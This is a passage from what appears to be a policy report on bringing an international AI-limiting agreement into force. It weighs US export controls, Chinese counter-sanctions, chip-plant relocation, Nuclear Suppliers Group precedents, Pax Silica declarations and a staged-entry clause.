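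Removing American parts would be much harder for ASML than it was for the satellite makers. ASML builds EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and their light source is American. DUV machines would be easier because the Japanese company Gigaphoton also makes suitable light sources. But removing American parts would avoid only the de minimis rule. The FDPR would still apply if the machine contained chips designed with American software, as nearly all chips are.

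A broad FDPR therefore removes the benefit of taking out a few American parts, but it increases the incentive to replace American technology altogether, which China is already trying to do. European and Japanese companies would need many years to do the same and might never find it worthwhile, so US authority over their machines looks secure for at least the first years of an AI agreement.

### Chinese rules that punish compliance

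Companies can break Chinese law by obeying US export rules. Since 2021 China's Commerce Ministry has been able to forbid companies to comply with foreign laws that it considers unjustified, and a separate law lets Chinese firms sue anyone who carries out foreign sanctions against them. According to Zhang, new regulations in April 2026 also allow Chinese authorities to freeze a foreign company's assets, restrict its trade and fine it for helping to implement laws that Beijing believes other countries wrongly apply beyond their borders.

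If the MATCH Act took effect and ASML stopped repairing machines at a plant owned by SMIC, the largest Chinese chipmaker, SMIC could sue in a Chinese court and the authorities could freeze ASML's local assets. If ASML kept repairing the machines, the United States could fine it up to twice the value of each transaction and cut off its supply of American parts. ASML could not make EUV machines without those parts, so losing them would hurt it more than losing its Chinese customers. It would probably follow the US rules and accept the losses in China.

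The Dutch government might also prefer an American rule to a treaty obligation because it could blame Washington, as it could in 2023. If it had ratified an agreement that China opposed, Beijing would hold both the government and ASML responsible.

### Export rules and ratification compared

The times for ratification are the earlier estimates for an agreement that limits chip production and allows inspections.

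| | US export rules | Ratification |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks for a Commerce Department rule; 5 to 10 months under the MATCH Act | 1–3 years or more for the Netherlands; 6 months to 4 years for South Korea |
| Coverage | Exports and servicing for chosen destinations | Can also limit production and use at home |
| Inspection rights | Only with the host government's permission | As the agreement provides |
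| Durability | A new administration can drop a rule; only Congress can repeal a statute | A party can withdraw, usually after giving notice |
| Legitimacy | Disputed by close allies | Based on consent |
| Limits on the United States | None | Same as for other parties |

US export rules are clearly faster than allied ratification. They are also well suited to denying chips and chipmaking machines to a non-party, which is the main reason to want the Netherlands as a required party. If the United States had ratified an AI agreement and kept its foreign direct product rule (FDPR), the drafters could probably make the Netherlands an ordinary party without losing much control over new machines. US rules could also limit stockpiling while allied parliaments deliberated, although a published deadline of up to ten months would give buyers time to stock up.

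US export rules could not easily replace ratification by Taiwan or South Korea. Like Taiwan's own export controls, they would neither cap chip output nor let inspectors in. The United States could make inspections a condition for supplying American tools and parts, and the foundries would find that hard to refuse. But the inspectors would work for the US government, and other parties to the agreement would have to trust whatever it chose to tell them.

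Rules that the executive branch makes alone are easy to reverse. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* overstates the durability of a statute when it argues that one would make the controls on chipmaking equipment almost immutable. The House version of the act would expire after five years, and a president can be slow to enforce a law he dislikes. The Dutch plan to ask for such restraint in enforcement.

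Allies already disputed the legitimacy of US export rules in June 1982, when President Reagan extended them to foreign companies that used American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered companies to fulfil their contracts, and a court in The Hague told the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver its goods. Reagan lifted the controls after five months. The EU could now respond similarly under a 1996 regulation that lets it forbid European companies to comply with foreign laws it lists. It used this power against US sanctions on Iran in 2018, but most large European companies left Iran anyway to protect their American business, and ASML would be even less able to defy US rules.

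Resentment of US export rules could still damage a later AI agreement. The Dutch parliament, which wrote to Congress, would have to approve the treaty, and after losing the argument over ASML, its members might see it as another American demand. They might instead welcome an agreement that also bound the United States.

Export rules cannot restrict AI development within the United States. Neither version of the MATCH Act limits how American companies train AI models or how many chips they use. By slowing other countries, export controls would increase the American lead. That suits a policy of competition with China, but it would defeat the purpose of an agreement meant to limit dangerous AI wherever companies develop it. Other governments would have little reason to accept limits that the country with most of the chips had avoided. US export law is therefore a weaker substitute for American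 ratification than for any other country's.

### If China joined the agreement

The MATCH Act would fit badly with an agreement that included China. Both versions of the bill define China as a country of concern whatever it does about AI. Under MIRI's draft treaty, parties could sell one another AI chips and, with approval, the machines that make them. If China ratified the treaty and admitted inspectors, US law would still require officials to refuse most of the machine exports, so China would have accepted the treaty's limits without getting the access it allows.

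The United States could use the controls in bargaining by offering to lift them in return for Chinese ratification. Trump made a trade of this kind in 2025, when he suspended for a year a rule that extended US controls to affiliates of listed Chinese companies, as part of a truce in which China suspended its new rare-earth controls. A president can make such an offer only if he has the power to lift the controls. The amuse on X article objects to the MATCH Act for this reason, since Congress would decide in advance which concessions were enough. Limiting the president's discretion in this way would help the controls outlast an administration, but it would also make them a poor inducement for China.

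Congress could reduce the conflict by adding a clause such as this:

> Controls under this Act do not apply to exports to a state while the President certifies that it is a party to the Agreement and that inspectors have access to every listed plant on its territory.

The clause would let China end the controls by joining and would restore them if China shut inspectors out. China would have to change its own rules to match, because its 2026 regulations could otherwise punish companies for carrying out the agreement's trade rules. Beijing would still have to trust the president to issue the certificate each time and a future Congress not to repeal the clause. Beijing would have a stronger guarantee if the agreement itself obliged the United States to lift the controls, but that obligation would need American ratification too.

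## When chip production moves to other states

US export rules can apply to an ASML machine wherever its buyer takes it, but an inspector needs permission from the government where the plant is located. Chip companies are building many of their new plants outside their home states, so an agreement based on where chips are made in 2026 could be poorly suited to the industry of 2030.

The effect depends on where a new plant goes:

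| New plant goes to | Before entry into force | After entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Another required party, as from Taiwan to Arizona | A list of names stays the same; under a production test, the host may gain a veto | Inspectors keep access, but the host depends less on the other parties |
| A state that could still join, such as Germany or Singapore | A list of names does not require the host; a production test counts the plant only if the host ratifies | Inspectors need the host's permission until it joins |
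| A non-party that intends to stay out | The ratifying states' share falls and may never reach the threshold | The plant's output escapes the limits |

An entry-into-force condition applies only once. If the parties later lose part of their share of chip production, the agreement remains in force and still binds them. Similarly, under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for it to enter into force, unless the treaty says otherwise.

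### Plants under construction in late 2026

TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and reached volume production around the start of 2025. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the plant makes 4 nm chips and now contributes to the company's profits. According to Reuters' *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030*, TSMC expected its Arizona output to grow 1.8-fold in 2026, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan.

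TSMC is building later plants faster. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that the first Arizona projects took up to three years to build, while TSMC now needs four or five quarters for a plant abroad. In January TSMC moved the start of mass production at its second Arizona plant from 2028 to the second half of 2027 (ANI's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*). In October its chairman, C.C. Wei, said it would start in the third quarter of 2027 (UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*).

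| Plant | State | Product | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | United States | 4 nm logic | In volume production |
| TSMC Arizona, second | United States | 3 nm logic | Tools going in; volume production in the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third | United States | 2 nm logic and newer | Under construction; tools from September 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, fourth | United States | Advanced logic | Site preparation |
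| Samsung Taylor, Texas | United States | Advanced logic | Under construction |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first | Japan | 22 and 28 nm logic | In volume production since the end of 2024 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, second | Japan | 3 nm logic | Volume production in 2028 |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | Japan | 2 nm logic | Test wafers since 2025; volume production planned for 2027 |
| TSMC Dresden | Germany | 28 to 12 nm logic | Production at the end of 2027 |
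| SK Hynix, Indiana | United States | HBM stacking and packaging | Planned for 2028 |

TSMC said in 2022 that its first two Arizona plants would have a combined capacity of more than 600,000 wafers a year. That equals 17–19% of the advanced logic wafers made worldwide in 2025, though world output will have grown by the time both plants run at full capacity. The two plants alone will not end US dependence on Taiwan, because TSMC's own CoWoS packaging lines are still there. Reuters reports that TSMC expected to start work on an Arizona packaging plant in 2026.

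TSMC may also build in Texas. It has filed for tax breaks on a $22.6 billion plant in Brazos County that would make 2 nm or newer chips, but production would not begin until 2031 (Downing, 2026, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*).

Samsung, by contrast, has reassigned about 110,000 wafers a month of planned foundry capacity to memory, where AI demand has pushed up sales, according to DIGITIMES's *三星11萬片晶圓代工預定產能轉往DRAM 先進製程產能集中台積電態勢加劇* (2026). The Taylor plant will be its only new foundry capacity up to 2030. DIGITIMES expects advanced production to become more concentrated in TSMC as a result, so control of the plants can narrow to one company even as they spread across more states.

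The German plant matters little for AI. It will mainly make chips for cars, at 12 nm or coarser, and the German government is paying €5 billion of its €10 billion cost (dpa-AFX's *Richtfest für neue Dresdner ESMC-Mikrochip-Fabrik* (2026)). Singapore's plants are similar. The joint venture there between the Taiwanese foundry VIS and the Dutch chipmaker NXP makes much older types of chip, and according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Texas Expansion That Could Top US$265B* (2026), the two companies are considering a second plant. Micron's new HBM packaging plant in Singapore is more relevant, because inspectors who count memory stacks would need access to it.

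Part of HBM production can also move to another state while the rest stays. The Indiana plant will stack and package memory chips that SK Hynix makes in South Korea. A treaty that counted HBM where companies stack it would credit the United States with production that South Korea could still stop. Counting memory wafers where they are made would avoid this.

### The January 2026 deal between Taiwan and the United States

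The US government is trying to speed up the move. In January 2026 Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI, and Taiwan's government promised a further $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, the United States cut its tariff on most Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. According to Hunnicutt's *U.S. and Taiwan reach trade deal*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain and production to the United States, and said companies that did not build there would probably face a 100% tariff.

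While a company builds an approved plant, the deal also lets it import up to 2.5 times the plant's capacity without extra tariffs. A company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could import 50,000 a month from Taiwan. The Supreme Court's ruling against other tariffs did not remove the threat of a chip tariff, which rests on a separate national-security law.

In July, TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment, bringing its American commitments to $265 billion. The new money is for at least four more 2 nm plants, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026). Even so, 40% looks far off. Taiwan's vice premier called it impossible. Joe Stockunas, who heads the American arm of the industry association SEMI, thinks the United States could reach 40% of the world's most advanced capacity, but perhaps only at the end of the 2030s (UDN's *SEMI美洲總裁：美最先進半導體占比至2030年代末上看4成*).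 SEMI's members sell equipment to these plants, so he has little reason to be pessimistic.

Most of this is growth abroad, without plant closures in Taiwan. TSMC plans to raise its capacity for 2 nm and newer chips by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, which would nearly triple it. MIC, a Taiwanese research institute, estimates that Taiwanese chipmakers have 83% of their capacity at home and will still have 79% there in 2030 (UDN's *資策會：半導體地位穩固 預估2030年境內產能占比79%*). MIC's estimate covers all kinds of chips, which hides the faster change at the leading edge. A forecast in Hartware puts about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2 nm and newer chips in the United States by 2030.

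### Who could block an 80% test in 2030

TrendForce has published several estimates of advanced capacity by location. Its 2023 figures, which Semiconductor Digest reproduces, cover processes of 16/14 nm and newer, a much wider range than the one in which TSMC has a 90% share. The 2021 figures and the first 2030 forecast come from TrendForce's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* (2025) and from SemiMedia (2025), which adds figures for South Korea and the earlier US share. The second forecast comes from SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025).

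| | 2021 | 2023 | 2030, forecast of March 2025 | 2030, forecast of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 71% | 68% | 58% | 55% |
| United States | 11% | 12% | 22% | 28% |
| South Korea | 12% | 11% | 7% | Not given |
| Taiwan and United States together | 82% | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Can block alone at 80% | Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan, United States | Taiwan, United States |

Taiwan was the only state with a veto based on chip production in the 2023 figures, the latest full breakdown in this report. By 2030 the United States would pass 20% and have one too. The Netherlands and South Korea would still be required under the separate thresholds for EUV machines and HBM, because ASML is not moving its final assembly and South Korea would have to lose about three-quarters of its HBM production to fall below 20%. The test would then require four states instead of three.

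The fourth row of the table matters more for inspections. Taiwan and the United States together hold 80–83% in every column, so once both have joined, moving plants from one to the other hardly changes what the agreement covers. Moving plants does change their bargaining positions. If the United States had its own advanced logic, packaging and HBM plants, it could leave the agreement and keep making complete AI chips for as long as its Dutch machines and Japanese materials lasted. Taiwan would have less to offer in return for American protection.

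Taiwan would keep its veto for a long time, though. Even if Lutnick's 40% moved to the United States at once, Taiwan's share would fall to 41% and the US share would rise to 39%, based on 2023 figures, and each could block the agreement. At the pace of the March 2025 forecast, about 1.4 points a year, Taiwan would not drop below 20% until the mid-2050s.

These forecasts could easily change. Van Gerven's article reports that in 2023 TrendForce expected the United States to have 17% of advanced capacity in 2027. TrendForce later raised that figure to 22%, then in March 2025 forecast 22% for 2030 instead. The United States has a veto in the first 2030 forecast by a margin of two points, which is smaller than the earlier five-point increase.

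Counting foundry capacity for every kind of chip would change the result more than any relocation of production. On that measure, the research firm Yole puts Taiwan's 2024 share at 23% (CRN Asia's *China could overtake Taiwan as world's biggest chip manufacturer by 2030*) and China's at 21%, and expects China's to reach 30% by 2030 (SemiWiki). An 80% test using these figures would give China a veto.

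### Whether the agreement would drive factories away

Companies already move plants for reasons unrelated to an AI agreement, such as tariffs, subsidies, customers' requests and the risk of war over Taiwan. An agreement would add its own costs. This example uses a plant that makes 20,000 wafers a month and sells them for $20,000 each, for annual sales of $4.8 billion. The inspection cost and the size of the production cut are assumptions.

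The table compares each treaty duty with two costs of escaping it. A company that abandoned a working plant would have to build another for about $22.6 billion, the cost of the Texas proposal. A company that was going to build anyway would pay only the extra cost of choosing a worse site, assumed here to be 20%, or $4.5 billion.

| Treaty duty | Cost per year | Years to equal a replacement plant | Years to equal the extra cost of a worse site |
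|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | $50 million | About 450 | 90 |
| A cap that idles a third of the plant | $1.6 billion in sales | 14 | 3 |
| A complete halt | $4.8 billion in sales | 5 | 1 |

Inspections would not drive chipmakers away. A strict cap is unlikely to make them abandon existing plants, but it could easily lead them to build the next one in another state. Lost sales overstate the loss because an idle plant buys fewer materials, but they leave out the years spent waiting for a new plant to start production. The 2026 Texas filing gives 2031 as the date for production, and the first Arizona plant took more than four years to go from announcement to volume production, even with experienced staff from Taiwan. Even Germany needs outside help, with 500 to 800 Taiwanese specialists due to go to Saxony in 2027 (UDN's *台積電德國廠估2027年底投產 德勒斯登台灣社群擴大*).

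A ban on exporting tools to non-parties would do the most to slow such a move. Tools and equipment account for $14 billion of the Texas plant's $22.6 billion cost, or 62%. Most of that spending falls in 2030, a year before production. A non-party could put up the building, but it couldn't make chips there without lithography machines and the other tools. The parties would also have several years to notice the construction before the tools were due.

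The ban would also have to cover used machines. Wei says TSMC is converting 5 nm tools to make 3 nm chips in Taiwan, which shows that companies can repurpose existing equipment. A company facing a cap at home might try to ship idle machines to a plant abroad. EUV machines are few and huge, and buyers need ASML to install them, so moving them would be hard to hide. Older DUV machines are easier to resell and could equip a plant that makes weaker 7 nm chips.

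The greater risk is that production moves to another party to the agreement. If Japan inspected its plants less strictly than Taiwan did, companies could build in Japan instead, since they could order the same tools for either place. Limits on each state's output would also lead states to compete over quotas, because every new plant would give its host an argument for a larger share. A single limit for each company, wherever its plants were, would remove that incentive.

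The problem may be worse in the months before entry into force. If the production test uses current data, each new plant raises its host state's share, and a government close to 20% could use subsidies or tariffs to gain a veto. A frozen list based on a past date doesn't create that incentive.

### Updating the list by vote or recount

Drafters could let governments change the list of required parties. Two organisations update lists of leading states this way, though they use them to fill seats on their governing bodies, not to determine when a treaty enters into force. Each year the IAEA's board designates the members most advanced in nuclear technology to sit on the next board. The ILO reserves ten government seats for the states "of chief industrial importance". India was left off the first list and won a place in 1922 after it objected.

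Before an AI agreement enters into force, it has no board to change the list of required states. The states that have already ratified would have to vote on changes, and they would be tempted to remove whichever state was asking for the most. That would limit a required state's power to hold out for concessions, but it would also break the promise to early ratifiers, who consented on the understanding that their main competitors would be bound too. A safer rule would allow a change only if an auditor found that a listed state's share had fallen below, say, 5% of every production step, or that a new state's share had risen above 20% of at least one, and two-thirds of the ratifying states then agreed.

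A periodic recount needs no vote, but it can move the target just as governments reach it. Suppose the ratifying states hold 81% in one count, but a large plant opens in a non-party state and their share falls to 78% in the next. They would then need another ratification. The total will change often. SEMI expects 13 new plants that use the standard 300 mm wafer to start up worldwide in 2026 and 23 in 2027. The treaty could require one count when it opens for signature and a second only if it has not entered into force after five years. Governments would then have a stable target, and the list could not become as outdated as the nuclear test ban treaty's.

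Once the agreement is in force, a recount can instead show which plants inspectors should visit and which ordinary parties have become important enough for a council seat. An error at that stage would be much easier to correct.

### Duties that follow the company or the machine

A party could require its companies to follow the agreement's rules at all their plants, including those abroad. If Taiwan did this, the rules would cover TSMC's plant in Dresden even if Germany had not joined. But TSMC will own only 70% of that plant, with three European partners holding the rest, and inspectors could not enter without German permission. A company could also avoid the rules by selling its plant to a foreign owner.

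Tying duties to the machine would close some of these gaps. IAEA inspections in Taiwan began on this principle, since they covered nuclear material and equipment that the United States had supplied. A chip agreement could say:

> A party may license the export of equipment listed in Annex C only to a plant in the territory of a party, and only if the plant's operator accepts inspection for as long as the equipment remains there.

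The clause would apply to TSMC, Samsung, Rapidus and companies that do not yet make chips, such as Tesla and SpaceX, which plan to build the Terafab plant in Texas. It would also require a state to join the agreement before it could host an advanced plant, which is the simplest way to address production moving to Germany or Singapore. It would not cover machines that ASML delivered before the agreement unless the parties made future servicing conditional on inspection. It would have no effect on a plant equipped entirely with Chinese tools.

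### A floor for the parties' share

Parties may hesitate to accept production limits that continue even if production moves elsewhere. A floor would let them suspend the limits if their combined share of world capacity fell below a set level. On TrendForce's March 2025 forecast, Taiwan, the United States and South Korea would together have 87% of advanced capacity in 2030. With a floor of 75%, the limits would stay in force if South Korea left, because the other two would still have 80%. If the United States left, the share would fall to 65% and the remaining parties could suspend the limits.

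A floor makes sense for a commodity such as tin, whose producers restricted output to make money, but it suits an AI agreement less well. Its parties would restrict output because they thought large-scale training was dangerous, and that danger would grow if outsiders expanded and the parties then lifted their own limits. A floor also gives the largest producers a new threat to make, because either Taiwan or the United States could release everyone from the limits by leaving.

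If governments insist on a floor, falling below it should suspend only production limits and leave inspections, chip registration and export bans in force. A suspension could also require a two-thirds vote and expire after a year, so that a temporary dip or a disputed estimate would not end the limits permanently.

### Joining, building up and leaving

MIRI is concerned that a state could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. North Korea is a partial precedent. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying power reactors, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Soviet reactors never arrived, and the plutonium came from North Korea's own reactor, so the treaty's trade benefits did not produce the bomb. But the case shows that a state can join to get equipment,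 and that a short notice period (three months in that treaty) does not stop a state that has already prepared.

MIRI's earlier draft treaty has a stricter rule on withdrawal. Under Article XV, a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and spend that time helping inspectors confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must put its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under the control of the treaty's agency or make them permanently inoperable. If it leaves and then works towards superintelligence, the other parties may still act against it.

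The rule is reasonable for equipment that a state acquired as a benefit of membership. Taiwan and the United States seem unlikely to accept it for plants they owned before they joined, since they would have to destroy a major industry to leave. That alone could stop them from ratifying. Drafters could limit the rule to equipment delivered after the agreement enters into force, but today's producers would then keep most of their capacity if they withdrew.

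A clause also cannot make a state that has decided to leave the agreement disable its own machines, so the parties need limits that take effect beforehand. Besides releasing equipment in stages, they could have ASML lease machines to new producers and keep the right to recall them. If a state expelled the inspectors, the supply ban suggested for Taiwan's plants would also end servicing in that state, and its chip output would decline within six months to two years.

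It could still make many chips in that time. At 60 large processors per wafer and an 80% yield, a plant processing 20,000 wafers a month could make 11.5 million processors a year, nearly half the number of H100-equivalents that the world may add in 2026, but it could finish only as many as it had high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for. The parties could therefore license either logic tools or memory tools to each newcomer, but not both, so that none could make complete AI chips after leaving the agreement.

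## Supplier groups, political declarations and staged entry

A licensing rule that lets newcomers buy tools for making logic chips or memory chips, but not both, works only if the Netherlands, Japan and the United States all apply it. They could agree on the rule without a treaty. Exporters of nuclear equipment have coordinated their rules this way since 1975, alongside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The drafters of an AI agreement could also build on political declarations that four of the five chip producers have signed, or let part of the agreement take effect before every producer has joined.

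### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group works

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not list the equipment whose export it restricts. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier governments, the Soviet Union among them, began meeting in London the next year, and export guidelines followed in 1978. The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 participating governments, including the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and, since 2004, China.

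The group has no founding treaty, secretariat or general budget, so no parliament had to ratify anything. The participants agree by consensus on a "trigger list" of nuclear goods and a second list of dual-use goods. Each government then applies the lists through its own export law:

1. It checks whether the item is on either list. Since 2004 it should also be able to stop unlisted goods meant for nuclear weapons.
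2. For an item on the trigger list, it requires the buyer's government to promise peaceful use. A buyer without nuclear weapons must also accept IAEA inspections of all its nuclear activities.
3. For a dual-use item, it consults any participant that has already refused a similar sale. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut" policy.
4. It grants or refuses the licence itself. The group does not vote on individual sales.

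This informality allowed suppliers to take part before the Non-Proliferation Treaty bound them. Japan attended the first meetings a year before it ratified the treaty, and France took part from the start but joined the treaty only in 1992. A chip-producing state whose parliament was slow to ratify an AI agreement could likewise apply common licensing rules in the meantime.

Governments outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group can adopt its guidelines by writing to the head of the IAEA, according to the group's *How can a government adhere to the NSG Guidelines?* Taiwan could adopt a chip suppliers' group's guidelines in the same way, provided that its letter went to the group's own contact point and not to a UN body.

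### Where the nuclear group has failed

The group was inactive from 1978 to 1991, according to its official history, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2019). During that time Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, bought dual-use equipment that the guidelines did not cover and used it in a secret weapons programme. The participants adopted their dual-use list only in 1992, after the programme was discovered.

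Another gap was factories in non-member countries such as Malaysia, where the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had centrifuge parts made. Malaysia would also matter to a chip suppliers' group, because it packages chips and seems to lie on a smuggling route for AI servers.

The participants have also made exceptions for political reasons. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept some reactors closed to inspectors, but in 2008 the participants agreed to let it buy listed goods for its inspected civilian plants (Nuclear Suppliers Group, *India NSG Exemption*, 2008). China later built more reactors in Pakistan, which did not meet the inspection condition either. China argued that it had promised the reactors before joining the group, and the other participants could not stop it.

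Joining did change Chinese law. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country rewrote two export regulations to match the group's guidelines, including the condition on inspections. The group therefore seems better at aligning routine licensing than at restraining a large supplier that wants to help an ally.

### What a chip version would need

| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Equivalent for chips |
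|---|---|
| Trigger list of nuclear goods | EUV and DUV immersion machines, HBM and AI chips |
| Dual-use list | Etch and deposition tools, photoresist and spare parts |
| IAEA inspections as a condition of supply | Inspections of the buyer's chip plants and large data centres |
| Consultation before approving a sale that another participant refused | The same, extended to repairs and software updates |

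The inspections are the hardest part to copy. The IAEA already existed when the nuclear suppliers first met, whereas a chip group would have no inspectors until the AI agreement created an agency. Until then, the group could require buyers to make promises and ASML to report where its machines are.

Like US export rules, a supplier group for chips could help deny chipmaking machines and memory chips to non-members, but it would not limit chip production or AI training within member countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group states that it has no mechanism for limiting supply.

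Requiring consensus would also be a problem. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group for arms and dual-use goods, covers chipmaking equipment and includes Russia but not China or Taiwan. Russia can block changes to the group's control lists, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan adopted their recent chip controls outside it. A new group could let participants update the lists even if one government objects. Its chair should rotate, as the nuclear group's does, because the Dutch government is wary of depending on Washington. In December 2026 Prime Minister Rob Jetten and the French president launched a coalition of European companies, including ASML, to reduce dependence on both the United States and China (IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026)).

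### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Seven countries signed its declaration at the start: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) includes the declaration's text. The signatories "encourage" partnerships in chips, minerals, energy and AI models, "seek" trusted data networks and "intend" to cooperate more closely on security. On export controls, they only "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their own policies. The text does not list goods, require signatories to refuse a licence or set out a procedure for complaints.

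The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, reprinted in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), is more specific about what to protect. Its ten signatories were the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They defined "sensitive technologies" to cover goods, software, knowledge and means of production whose transfer to "hostile actors" would give a military or intelligence advantage. They also defined critical infrastructure, which includes ports and energy systems, and decided to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five, including one on supply chains and one on security.

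| Chip producer | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Japan, South Korea | Signed in December 2025 | Signed on 15 November 2026 |
| Netherlands | Signed on 23 June 2026 | Not among the first ten; the US official in charge expected it to sign that week |
| Taiwan | Endorsed the principles only | Not among the first ten |

Neither text creates legal obligations. The European Commission joined Pax Silica on the understanding that the declaration was "not legally binding" and left the EU's export controls unaffected, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The Netherlands, which some lists wrongly count as a founding member, signed in June, but this did not settle its dispute with Washington over ASML's sales.

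Even these signatures took time. France held up the Commission's request to join in March (Agence Europe, *Semiconductors*), and the Dutch government said it had waited for its European partners (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

The declarations could still help the drafters of an AI agreement. The San Francisco working groups could turn the definition of sensitive technologies into a control list, and officials who already meet regularly could negotiate a supplier group faster.

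### Whether China could join such a group

The US State Department has described Pax Silica as "not about isolating others" (The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*), and neither declaration names China. But Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts (2026), of the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs, describe Pax Silica's aim as a "China-free" ecosystem. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng 2026) reports that on the day ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to keep companies based in China from using advanced American AI chips in third countries' data centres. The next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman criticised "exclusive groupings" in AI.

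The declarations' economic aims also complicate an agreement to limit AI. The San Francisco signatories want growth led by "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI since September. Another Pax Silica text, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35 signatories by August. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A government could sign that statement and later ratify training limits, but its opponents would point out the contradiction.

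The Soviet Union took part in the first nuclear suppliers' meetings, which shows that rivals can coordinate exports. But both superpowers wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, while today's chip controls are mainly meant to hold back China itself. A supplier group that hoped to admit China would have to judge buyers by whether they accept inspections, regardless of their alliances, and would have to sell machines to China if it accepted inspections.

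Admission should also follow published criteria instead of consensus. India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, and China has opposed its admission. If every existing participant in a chip group could likewise block new members, the United States or Japan could keep China out even after it had opened its plants, so China would have little reason to open them.

### A clause for staged entry

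The drafters could instead keep everything in one treaty but start its parts at different times. The 1973 convention on pollution from ships (MARPOL) has separate annexes for different kinds of pollution. It entered into force in 1983 with rules on oil. The annexes on garbage and sewage could each take effect only after 15 states together holding half the world's merchant tonnage had accepted them, which happened in 1988 for garbage and 2003 for sewage.

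Scher and colleagues also want to build up their agreement in stages. An entry-into-force clause for a staged chip agreement could read:

> 1. The articles on AI training, chip registration and data-centre inspections take effect 30 days after the United States and nine other states have ratified.
> 2. The articles on chip plants, memory plants and lithography machines each take effect 30 days after the participants host at least 90% of world capacity for that kind of production.
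> 3. A government counts as a participant if it has ratified, or if it has accepted the same duties in writing, put them into its law and admitted inspectors.

The United States is a required party for the core duties because it has most of the world's AI chips. American senators would probably want the clause to name China as well, which would give Beijing a veto.

The table applies the clause to two cases, assuming that the core duties are already in force. It uses the capacity shares by location from the earlier example, in which Taiwan has 80% of leading-edge fabrication, the United States 15% and South Korea 5%. In the same example, South Korea has 82% of HBM, Taiwan 12% and Japan 6%. For machines, the table counts the final assembly of EUV equipment.

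| Article | Netherlands late, other four in | Taiwan outside, other four in | Taiwan counted through a parallel instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plants | 100%: starts | 20%: waits | 100%: starts |
| Memory plants | 100%: starts | 88%: waits | 100%: starts |
| Lithography machines | 0%: waits | 100%: starts | 100%: starts |

If the Dutch parliament took two years longer than the others to ratify, only the article on machines would be delayed. Existing Dutch licences and US export rules would have to restrict sales in the meantime. If they did not, China would import about 180 more DUV immersion machines at its recent rate. Under a strict condition for entry into force, the same delay would also hold up the training limits and plant inspections.

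The drafters would need to exempt producing states that join late from any ban on trade with non-parties. Otherwise ASML's American subsidiary could not ship light sources to the Netherlands, and TSMC and Samsung would get no new EUV machines while the Dutch parliament debated ratification.

Taiwan's case depends on the third paragraph of the clause. If only ratifications counted, the article on chip plants could not take effect, and the article on memory plants would fall two points short of its threshold because of Micron's factories in Taiwan. A parallel declaration would satisfy the third paragraph only if it came with the implementing law and three-way inspection agreement suggested earlier.

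Staged entry also reduces how much money a late producer can demand. If the whole agreement is worth $16 billion to the other parties and the core duties alone are worth $10 billion, a state that can block only the remaining duties can ask for at most $6 billion. But the parties risk having only the core duties in force for a long time, as shipping nations waited 20 years for the sewage rules. Each year without production limits would add millions of chips for inspectors to find and monitor.

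### Council seats as an inducement

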